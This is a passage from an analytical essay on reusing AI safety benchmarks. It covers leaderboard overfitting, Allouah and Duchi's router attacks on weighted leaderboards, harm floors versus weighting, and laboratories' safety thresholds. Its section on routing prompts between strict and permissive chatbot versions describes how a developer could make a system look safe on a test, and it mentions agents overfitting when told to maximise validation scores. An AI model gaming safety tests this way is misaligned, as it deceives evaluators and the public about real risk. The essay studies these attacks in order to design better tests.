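Suppose A's developer tries 100 versions of its system. Each would fail 9% of hate prompts in the long run, but they fail on different ones. On a hidden set of 1,000 prompts, their measured failure rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, and the best version would typically fail about 6.7%. If the testers wrote 1,000 new prompts, that version would fail about 9% of them.

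Combining versions works even better. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition in which entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. The vote adds up their small advantages over chance. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the vote would match about 57% of the test's labels but only half of any new ones. The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels in the test.

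Real competitors do something similar. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows a public leaderboard during a contest but decides the winners on separate data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson contest with almost 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and came first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one.

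### Announcing only clear records

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what each submission reveals. The testers choose a step η and compare a new system's measured failure rate r with R, the best rate announced so far:

if r < R − η, announce r, rounded to the nearest multiple of η; otherwise, repeat R.

A developer whose new version is slightly better gets the same answer as one whose version is much worse. Because rates lie between 0 and 1, a step of 0.01 allows at most about 100 announcements, however many versions developers submit. In the guessing attack, only six or seven of the 400 random guesses would set a record, so the attacker would have little to combine.

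Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's worst error after k submissions, scored on n test examples, grows roughly as (log k / n)^(1/3), far more slowly in k than √(k/n). They also reran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest through a version that chooses the step size automatically, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places.

The Ladder may also explain why years of reusing test sets have caused less overfitting than theory allows. Researchers who react only when a result clearly beats the previous best follow much the same rule. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little sign of severe overfitting.

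*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the rule can fail badly when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, the test must be about M times as large to stay equally accurate. This is because each account has its own best score to beat. Letting readers choose their weights has a similar effect.

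### Many weightings, many records

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study a "weighted leaderboard" with d criteria, which in a safety test would be the hazard categories. Let R(f) be the list of system f's true failure rates. In each round t, a developer submits a system f_t and a reader asks for a weighting w_t from a permitted set W. The testers then estimate the best true score so far under that weighting, where

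V_t(w) = the smallest of w·R(f_1), …, w·R(f_t),

and w·R is the weighted sum of the failure rates. They succeed if every answer is, with high probability, within a chosen error ε of the truth.

The difficulty depends on how many records are possible. Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity, M_W(d, γ), as the length of the longest sequence of profiles b_1, b_2, … in which each new profile beats all the earlier ones by at least γ under some permitted weighting. In symbols, for each new profile b_t there must be a weighting w_t in W such that

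w_t·(b_s − b_t) ≥ γ for every earlier profile b_s.

Their example has two criteria, with lower scores being better, and three profiles: (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the profiles score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second beats the first by 0.1 and the third sets no record. But if a reader puts all the weight on the second criterion, the third profile scores 0.1 and beats the others by at least 0.3. All three profiles can therefore set records by a margin of at least 0.1.

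In that example, putting all the weight on the second criterion from the start would also have produced three records. But suppose the developers of the four invented systems submit them in the order D, B, A, C. With equal weights, only D (as the first entry) and B set records. If readers can choose any weights, all four do: B beats D by 2 points on self-harm, A then leads by 3 points on weapons help, and C leads by 1 point on hate. No single weighting could produce all four records, because any weighting that puts A ahead of B also puts A ahead of C.

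With one fixed weighting and a margin of 0.1, a sequence can have at most 11 records. If readers can look at any one of d categories at a time, the limit is 1 + 10d, or 121 for 12 categories. If they can mix categories freely, the limit can grow exponentially with d.

The main theorem gives the test size n needed for a fixed, small error:

- For any fixed number of criteria, n grows in proportion to log k.
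- Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, n grows in proportion to √k.

When the number of submissions k rises from 100 to a million, log k triples but √k becomes 100 times larger. Testers would face the same √k growth if they had to give an accurate score for every submission, so announcing only the records no longer gives them an advantage. An attacker can arrange the submissions so that each is certain to be the best under its own weighting. The testers must then report its score, including any part that is due to luck with those particular prompts.

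An attacker can still narrow down a system's score when the weightings are fixed in advance and only the winner is named. They can repeatedly enter the system alongside others whose scores are known and see which wins.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't give a practical value for the constant, so MLCommons couldn't use it to decide whether 12 categories are too many.

### Routing prompts between two models

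Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real tests of language models, using stored results. For each test they picked two models that were good at different questions and built "routers", rules that randomly send each question to one model or the other. They made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others.

The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. With detailed feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission dominated that router. With a single score, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. The attacker then combined the promising routers into a final router that decided by majority vote. A "false winner" is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on held-back questions.

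| Test | Criteria | False winners, detailed feedback | False winners, single score | Score gap, detailed feedback | Score gap, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.36 | 3.86 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.54 | 7.22 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.62 | 2.00 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.93 | 3.48 |
| Average | – | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.36 | 4.14 |

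Each test had 250 trials. The score gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best score on the held-back questions. In nine out of ten trials, the gap was no bigger than the figure shown. No final router came first on the held-back questions in any trial.

HELM Lite shows most clearly how detail helps the attacker. Only two random routers set an overall record across all 250 trials, so feedback on overall records gave the attacker almost nothing to combine. Detailed feedback revealed about 13,000 routers in each trial.

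The single-score leaderboard reported every record, however small, so the 48.5% isn't the Ladder's failure rate. When the researchers required a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score and 66.8% with detailed feedback. Some of the tests also made false wins easy. LiveBench had just 204 reused questions, and on the Open LLM Leaderboard the router had to beat only seven models.

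These were deliberate attacks on capability tests. On a safety test, a developer could route prompts between a strict and a permissive version of its chatbot. That could let the chatbot answer most requests and still look safe.

### Does ordinary development cause the problem?

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often developers run into this by accident. The evidence on single scores is fairly reassuring. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026) trained 36,000 models on five datasets and compared choosing the training settings on separate data with choosing them on the test itself. Using the test inflated the scores, but usually by less than they varied from run to run. The models' rankings hardly changed when all of them had the same advantage. However, each choice was among only 30 combinations of settings.

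In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat their previous best did as well as agents that saw exact scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data.

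Neither study gave developers scores by category, so neither tests the case Allouah and Duchi worry about. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments also make it easier to submit many times. A developer can also overfit without retraining a model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar "winner's curse" when people search for the instructions that make a language model score best.

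### What the remedies cost

Testers could permit fewer weightings. If they required every category to have at least a quarter of the weight, systems D, B, A and C would again produce only two records, because B wins throughout that range. But the counterterrorism agency would never learn that A suits it better. The testers would also have to stop publishing full score profiles, since anyone who has them can apply a forbidden weighting.

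Allouah and Duchi's own remedy, the Frontier Ladder, keeps all the weightings. The testers check whether a new system would clearly beat those already announced under at least one permitted weighting. If so, they publish its whole profile with random noise added. Otherwise, they publish nothing new. The method builds on *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), which showed that adding noise can reduce the original Ladder's worst-case error.

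The agency would now hear about A, but the published algorithm adds too much noise to be practical. For a test with three categories of 1,000 prompts each and 100 submissions, the noise would have a standard deviation more than 100 times the range of possible scores, even at the loosest accuracy the proof covers (an error of up to 10 points). Much less noise might work in practice, and Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler methods could work for tests of realistic size.

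*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) also uses noisy answers to let people reuse a hidden dataset. Modest noise hides small differences. If the testers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to each failure rate, C's lead over B on hate would reverse about a quarter of the time, while A's 3-point lead over B on weapons help would reverse about 2% of the time.

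Readers lose less if detailed scores are only delayed. Kaggle's private leaderboard works this way, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, and AILuminate similarly separates practice prompts from official ones. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the 12,000 prompts in each set are random draws from the same pool, so luck with the practice prompts shouldn't carry over to the official test. However, MLCommons uses the same private grader for its online practice test and the official one, so a developer who practised often could learn what the grader misses and score better on the official test as a result.

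MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a plan to replace AILuminate's prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish well between systems. The plan needs a steady supply of writers and human reviewers, and a check after each change that all 12 categories still have enough coverage. Few tests have a similar plan. MLCommons cites an assessment of 26 benchmarks in which the median longevity score was 5 out of 100 and AILuminate scored 75.

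Automation can make new prompts cheaper to produce, but they may differ in difficulty from the originals. Those in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) are harder on average, especially for models that comply more readily. A model's score could therefore get worse without any change in the model. Testers can distinguish this effect from overfitting by running several systems on both sets. If A's failure rate rises much more than the rates of systems whose developers never saw any results, overfitting is a likely reason.

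Testers could also publish retired prompts with their answers and grades, leaving out any dangerous material. People who define harm differently could then regrade the answers without making the current test easier to overfit.

### Who needs the detail, and when

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing what a test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does, while keeping private its prompts, answer keys and rules for grading and combining scores. They cite economic research in which hiding how measures are weighted makes people spread their effort across several of them. Letting readers choose the weights could have the same effect, because a developer can't be sure which weights its customers will use.

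Publishing a test's design builds trust, but readers who disagree with the grades still need to see the answers, such as A's 60 borderline ones. Publishing those answers would also show A's developer exactly which refusals to add. Even if they are withheld, the test isn't fully secret. Truong and colleagues point out that testing a commercial model online means sending the prompts to its developer, who may log them.

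Readers and developers mostly want details about different systems, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. A school needs the full profile of each chatbot it might buy, perhaps a few dozen a year. A developer gains most from the profiles of thousands of versions that nobody else will ever use. The difference between log k and √k matters much less with 100 submissions than with a million.

Testers could therefore publish full profiles of released systems and give developers only coarse results on unreleased ones. They could also publish how many versions each developer submitted, so readers know how much feedback each one received. Parties that want to regrade answers could do so under supervision, provided they don't pass the details to developers. The test would still gradually become less reliable, since each published profile gives every developer some information, but testers would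 have more time to write new prompts.

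## Should some harms be exempt from weighting?

Whatever weights a reader chooses, a weighted sum lets good results in one category offset bad results in another. With equal weights, B beats A because it fails less often on hate and self-harm, although it fails four times as often on weapons help. B would still have the lower average if its failure rate for weapons help rose from 4% to just under 8%.

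A heavier weight means a system needs larger improvements elsewhere to make this trade, but doesn't prevent it. Under the 80/10/10 weighting, a new system that failed on 2.7% of weapons prompts and on nothing else would score 2.16 and beat A's 2.2. The counterterrorism agency would end up with a system that helps with weapons nearly three times as often as A, in return for better behaviour on subjects the agency cares little about.

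Someone who thinks good behaviour elsewhere can never make up for help with nerve gas needs a rule other than weighting. The simplest is a floor, a minimum standard that every system must meet in one category. If the agency rejects every system that fails on more than 2% of weapons prompts, only A remains, whatever the weights.

### Floors, worst categories and strict priority

To use floors, a reader sets a limit c for each category that needs one, discards every system whose failure rate r is above c in any of those categories, and ranks the rest by their weighted sums.

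Another rule ranks each system by its worst category, using M = the largest of its failure rates r1, r2 and r3. A third gives one harm strict priority. If weapons help comes first, system X ranks above system Y when

r1(X) < r1(Y), or r1(X) = r1(Y) and X does better in the next category.

| Rule | Order of the example systems |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | B, then A and D tied, then C |
| At most 2% on weapons help, then equal weights | A (the others are out) |
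| Worst category | B (4), D (6), C (8), A (9) |
| Strict priority for weapons help | A, B, D, C |

The main defect of a floor is that systems close to it pass or fail by chance. With 1,000 prompts, a system with a true failure rate of 1.8% would fail a 2% floor about 27% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2.2% would pass nearly 40% of the time. With only 100 prompts, B would pass almost a quarter of the time, despite its true failure rate of 4%.

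Testers can reduce this problem by comparing the floor with the top of the margin of error rather than with the measured rate. A would still pass with 10 failures in 1,000, because its one-sided 95% limit is about 1.7%. With one failure in 100, the limit would be about 4.7%, so A would fail for lack of evidence. Failing a system for lack of evidence seems right when the harm is serious, but testers would need a large set of prompts for every floor.

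Floors can also rule out every system. If the agency added a 5% floor for hate, A would fail too. A regulator might accept that no system is good enough, but a school that has to pick one would need to relax a floor.

Ranking by the worst category ignores the other categories. A system that failed 9% of the time in all three categories would tie with A, and eliminating A's weapons failures would not improve its rank. The rule also treats 9% on hate as worse than 6% on weapons help. A reader could first multiply each rate by a severity score, but those scores are weights. The worst of many noisy results also tends to overstate the true failure rate. A system with a true failure rate of 5% in each of 12 categories would typically have a worst result of about 6% with 1,000 prompts per category, and about 8.5% with 100.

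Strict priority lets a trivial difference outweigh a huge one. A system with 0.9% on weapons help and 90% on everything else would beat A because of one answer in a thousand. Treating small differences as ties doesn't fully solve this, because the rankings can then form a cycle, even for a single reader. Suppose three systems have weapons rates of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6% and hate rates of 5, 4 and 3%, and weapons rates less than a point apart count as tied. The 1.8% system beats the 1.0% system on hate, and the 2.6% system beats the 1.8% system on hate, but the 1.0% system beats the 2.6% system on weapons help.

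I think floors are the best of the three, because testers can reduce their main defect by writing more prompts for the few categories that need them. But a floor on harm rewards a system that refuses everything, so it works best alongside a limit on refusals, such as the 5% cap in China's 2024 requirements.

### Thresholds that laboratories and the EU use

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the EU code for general-purpose AI, works much like a set of minimum standards. A developer that signs it may release a model only if it judges each serious risk from the model, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. A low risk of manipulation therefore can't offset a high risk of biological weapons.

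The code also requires a safety margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after the test, tests failing to bring out everything the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. For the four risks the code names, developers must define measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

The code lets developers set the levels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must define their criteria in advance, so they can't loosen them just before a release. But two developers could both follow the code and still accept different amounts of risk.

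OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each dangerous capability it tracks. OpenAI can release a model with "High" capability only once it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

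In August the company had to apply it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It treated this uncertainty as a reason to act, much as a tester would when comparing the floor with the top of the margin of error. It introduced stricter security controls and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them, but it didn't announce a halt to all development. It also didn't explain whether the new controls met the Critical standard, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had satisfied the condition for continuing.

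Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise decides on each risk separately. It adds "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer look before a model reaches a dangerous level. However, when Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do. It may also accept weaker protection against theft of a model if it thinks the benefits of letting everyone download the model outweigh the risks. Similarly, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI admits the change publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival.

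In these frameworks, good results on one harm can't offset bad results on another, but benefits and competitors' behaviour sometimes can. The argument for considering competitors' behaviour is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But several developers could each justify releasing a model by pointing to the others, and together create a risk that none would have accepted alone.

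Anthropic has moved further from fixed limits. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but a limit that applies only when competitors also respect it gives much less assurance to a reader who wanted the harm ruled out.

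### Can test prompts show that a rare harm is rare enough?

None of these thresholds is simply a failure rate like A's 1%, which makes sense because very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate. If a system gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 weapons prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts). At that rate, a million such requests a year would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. To show that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million prompts without a failure, and a grader that almost never made a mistake.

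An attacker can also keep trying. If A fails on 1% of attempts and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer. The chance is 98% for B. Only A passes the 2% floor, but neither would stop a patient attacker.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much an answer would help. OpenAI therefore tests for dangerous capabilities using a version of the model that rarely refuses, along with the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world. Yu and colleagues recommend treating safety benchmark results as lower bounds on risk in use, and adding a safety margin as engineers do.

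Failure rates are much better evidence that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. A system that has refused a thousand requests for a nerve agent recipe may still be unsafe, since a single usable recipe would be enough to show that it is. For common harms such as hate, where one bad answer is unlikely to be a disaster, a minimum standard based on the failure rate makes more sense.

Laboratories fill the gap with judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group considers all the evidence about a model, including its test scores. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, and warns that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. People who define safety differently could agree that nobody should trade away protection against biological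 weapons, and still disagree about whether a given argument was strong.

### Is there a minimum that everyone shares?

Some people who support floors would apply a few of them to every test. They argue that nearly everyone condemns certain harms, such as mass killing and the sexual abuse of children, so there is no need to let each party decide whether those harms count. Opponents argue that whoever writes the list will include their own values and call them universal.

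Neither side gets quite what it wants from the overlap between governments' rules. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists ten categories shared by EU, US and Chinese rules. They mostly concern matters such as privacy and discrimination, with no separate entry for weapons, self-harm or child sexual abuse. A common minimum built from this list would put protection against unlicensed financial advice ahead of protection against nerve gas.

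But the study counted only what a few AI rules mention, and governments often ban things outside their AI rules. Like most countries, China, the US and every EU member belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they agree about chemical weapons far more firmly than their AI rules suggest. The shared list also counts against the claim that any common list must be one party's values in disguise, since three very different governments independently named the same categories. They may mean different things by those categories, though, because what a ban on "violating specific rights" covers depends on which rights a country recognises.

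Counting how many companies' policies mention a harm is a poor way to find a moral consensus. Of the 13 sets of policies in the study, 12 named child sexual abuse content and 12 named monetised sexual content. Almost everyone condemns the first, but many countries allow adults to sell pornography. Companies may prohibit it because of its legal and commercial risks, which would be an odd reason to impose the same prohibition on every test. Only Baidu's policies didn't name child sexual abuse content, and this is little evidence that Baidu approves of it.

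People who agree on which harms matter may still set different thresholds for them. The EU code and the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cover chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so an attack with 500 casualties would fall short. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms as extreme as threats to human existence. The baselines for measuring AI's help also differ, and a later baseline treats more of that help as normal. OpenAI counts help for a novice if it goes meaningfully beyond the tools available in 2021. For more advanced weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

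A short common minimum still seems justified to me, covering weapons that could kill large numbers of people and the sexual abuse of children. It would impose less than its critics fear, because any party could add stricter minimums or weight the other categories as it liked. The minimum would still reflect value judgments. A chemistry teacher might find that it makes systems refuse too much, and people will lobby to expand the list. Whoever maintains the list should therefore have to show agreement from outside their own country and industry before adding anything.

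### When one party's safety is another's censorship

Some parties would use a floor to suppress speech. The Chinese rules in the 2024 study require ethical review for systems "capable of mobilizing public opinion", and treat damage to a person's honour and reputation as a risk. A rule about reputation can protect officials from true accusations as well as private citizens from lies.

Suppose a test that serves many definitions of safety adds a category called "subverting state power", and reports that B fails 2% of the time and A fails 40%. Critics could object that the testers have made censorship look like a technical standard. The results appear beside those for weapons and self-harm, in the same format, as though answering a question about a banned protest were a similar kind of failure.

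The usual reply is that publishing the category separately exposes the choice. If the testers averaged it into a broad score for "societal harm", B would look safer and few readers would know why. If they give it its own column and name the rule and who wrote it, readers can see that B's good result comes from avoiding criticism of the government. Readers can then give the column no weight or treat it as a warning. A newspaper could ask for new grades that count evasive answers as failures.

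This reply is a convincing argument against hiding the category in an average, but a less convincing defence of running the test at all. Measuring censorship accurately makes it easier to enforce, because the government gets a set of prompts and a grader to check that developers comply, and developers get a target to aim for. Exposure also mainly helps people who are free to read the report and complain about it, and those who lose most from the rule may be unable to do either. If the government requires a minimum score in the category, other people's weights won't matter to a developer that wants to sell there.

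Testers can reduce the harm by labelling such results "compliance with" a named rule and keeping them out of anything called a safety score. They could also publish how often a system answers the same questions accurately, to show how much accuracy it loses by obeying the rule. Sometimes they should refuse to build the test. Refusing is a value judgement, so testers who do it can no longer claim to be neutral between all definitions of safety. I think refusing is worth giving up that claim, but they should apply the same standard to every government. American rules on ideological neutrality and European bans on Holocaust denial also restrict what a system may say, though the reasons and penalties differ greatly.

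### Who should set the floors?

A school that chooses a homework chatbot mostly accepts risks for its own pupils, so it has a good claim to set its own weights. If the same chatbot helps someone make a weapon, the victims will probably be strangers who had no say in the purchase. This is the best reason to exempt some harms from the buyer's weighting, and it also counts against letting developers set the floors, since they profit from the release.

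At present, developers mostly set them. At OpenAI, the internal safety group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers these risks, requires developers to explain whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions to proceed, but it doesn't require them to give outsiders a vote. It mentions surveys and community consultations only as possible ways to gather information about a risk. Anthropic itself argues that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

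The public can contribute more than this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. Participants voted on other people's statements and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

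Anthropic then trained one small model on each set. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of BBQ, the test of stereotypes. This is decent evidence that public input needn't make a system worse, but weaker evidence that the public was in charge, because the organisers chose whom to invite, removed some statements and rewrote others to suit the training method.

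The exercise also dropped statements that divided people, such as those on whether the common good should come before individual liberty. That makes sense when looking for a common minimum, but these are the disagreements that weights would have to express. Votes for or against a statement don't show how much people care about it or how much risk they would accept.

A panel that set floors would need harder questions, such as how many harmless chemistry requests a system may refuse in order to prevent one dangerous answer. It could hear from both teachers and weapons experts before considering them. Organisers of a worldwide floor would need panels in many countries, and would need to take answers in private where people can't safely criticise their government. The panels could decide which harms nobody may trade away and how much risk is tolerable, while specialists determine whether any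 available test can show that a system meets the standard.
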